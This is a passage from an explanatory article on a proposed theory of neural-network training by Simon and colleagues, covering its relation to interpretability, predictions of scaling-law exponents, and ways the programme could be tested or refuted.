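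Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope that each will help the other. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal values, and a theory of training might show when that is true. They also compare their theory's role to that of evolution in biology. That comparison fits the two gaps well, because William Harvey worked out how blood circulates in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin explained how hearts came to exist, and Darwin's theory does not explain what a heart does.

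### Results that would settle the matter

The clearest test for a theory of training is to predict the exponent of a scaling law before anyone trains the models. A theorist would measure some properties of a new dataset, take the architecture and the optimiser into account, and publish a predicted exponent for others to check. The prediction would have to be quite accurate, because halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation if the exponent is 0.05, but only about 100,000 times as much if it is 0.06. Nobody can make such predictions reliably yet, though Simon and colleagues report that recent work has made a start. If such predictions worked for several kinds of data, it would be very hard to argue that no general theory exists.

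A failure to find a theory would be harder to interpret, since the right one might come later. But some of the ideas behind the programme can be refuted. Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones, and that being finite saves data, time and computation but otherwise only makes them worse. Simon and colleagues say that this belief would be false if being finite had a general benefit that people could get in no other way.

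Researchers could test an explanation of a particular network by checking whether it predicts something that ordinary testing missed. They could study the network and write down which new inputs it will get wrong, and how, before trying them. They could also measure how long the explanation must be. If explanations of useful networks kept turning out nearly as long as the networks themselves, Wolfram would have been right about those networks, even if there were a complete theory of training.
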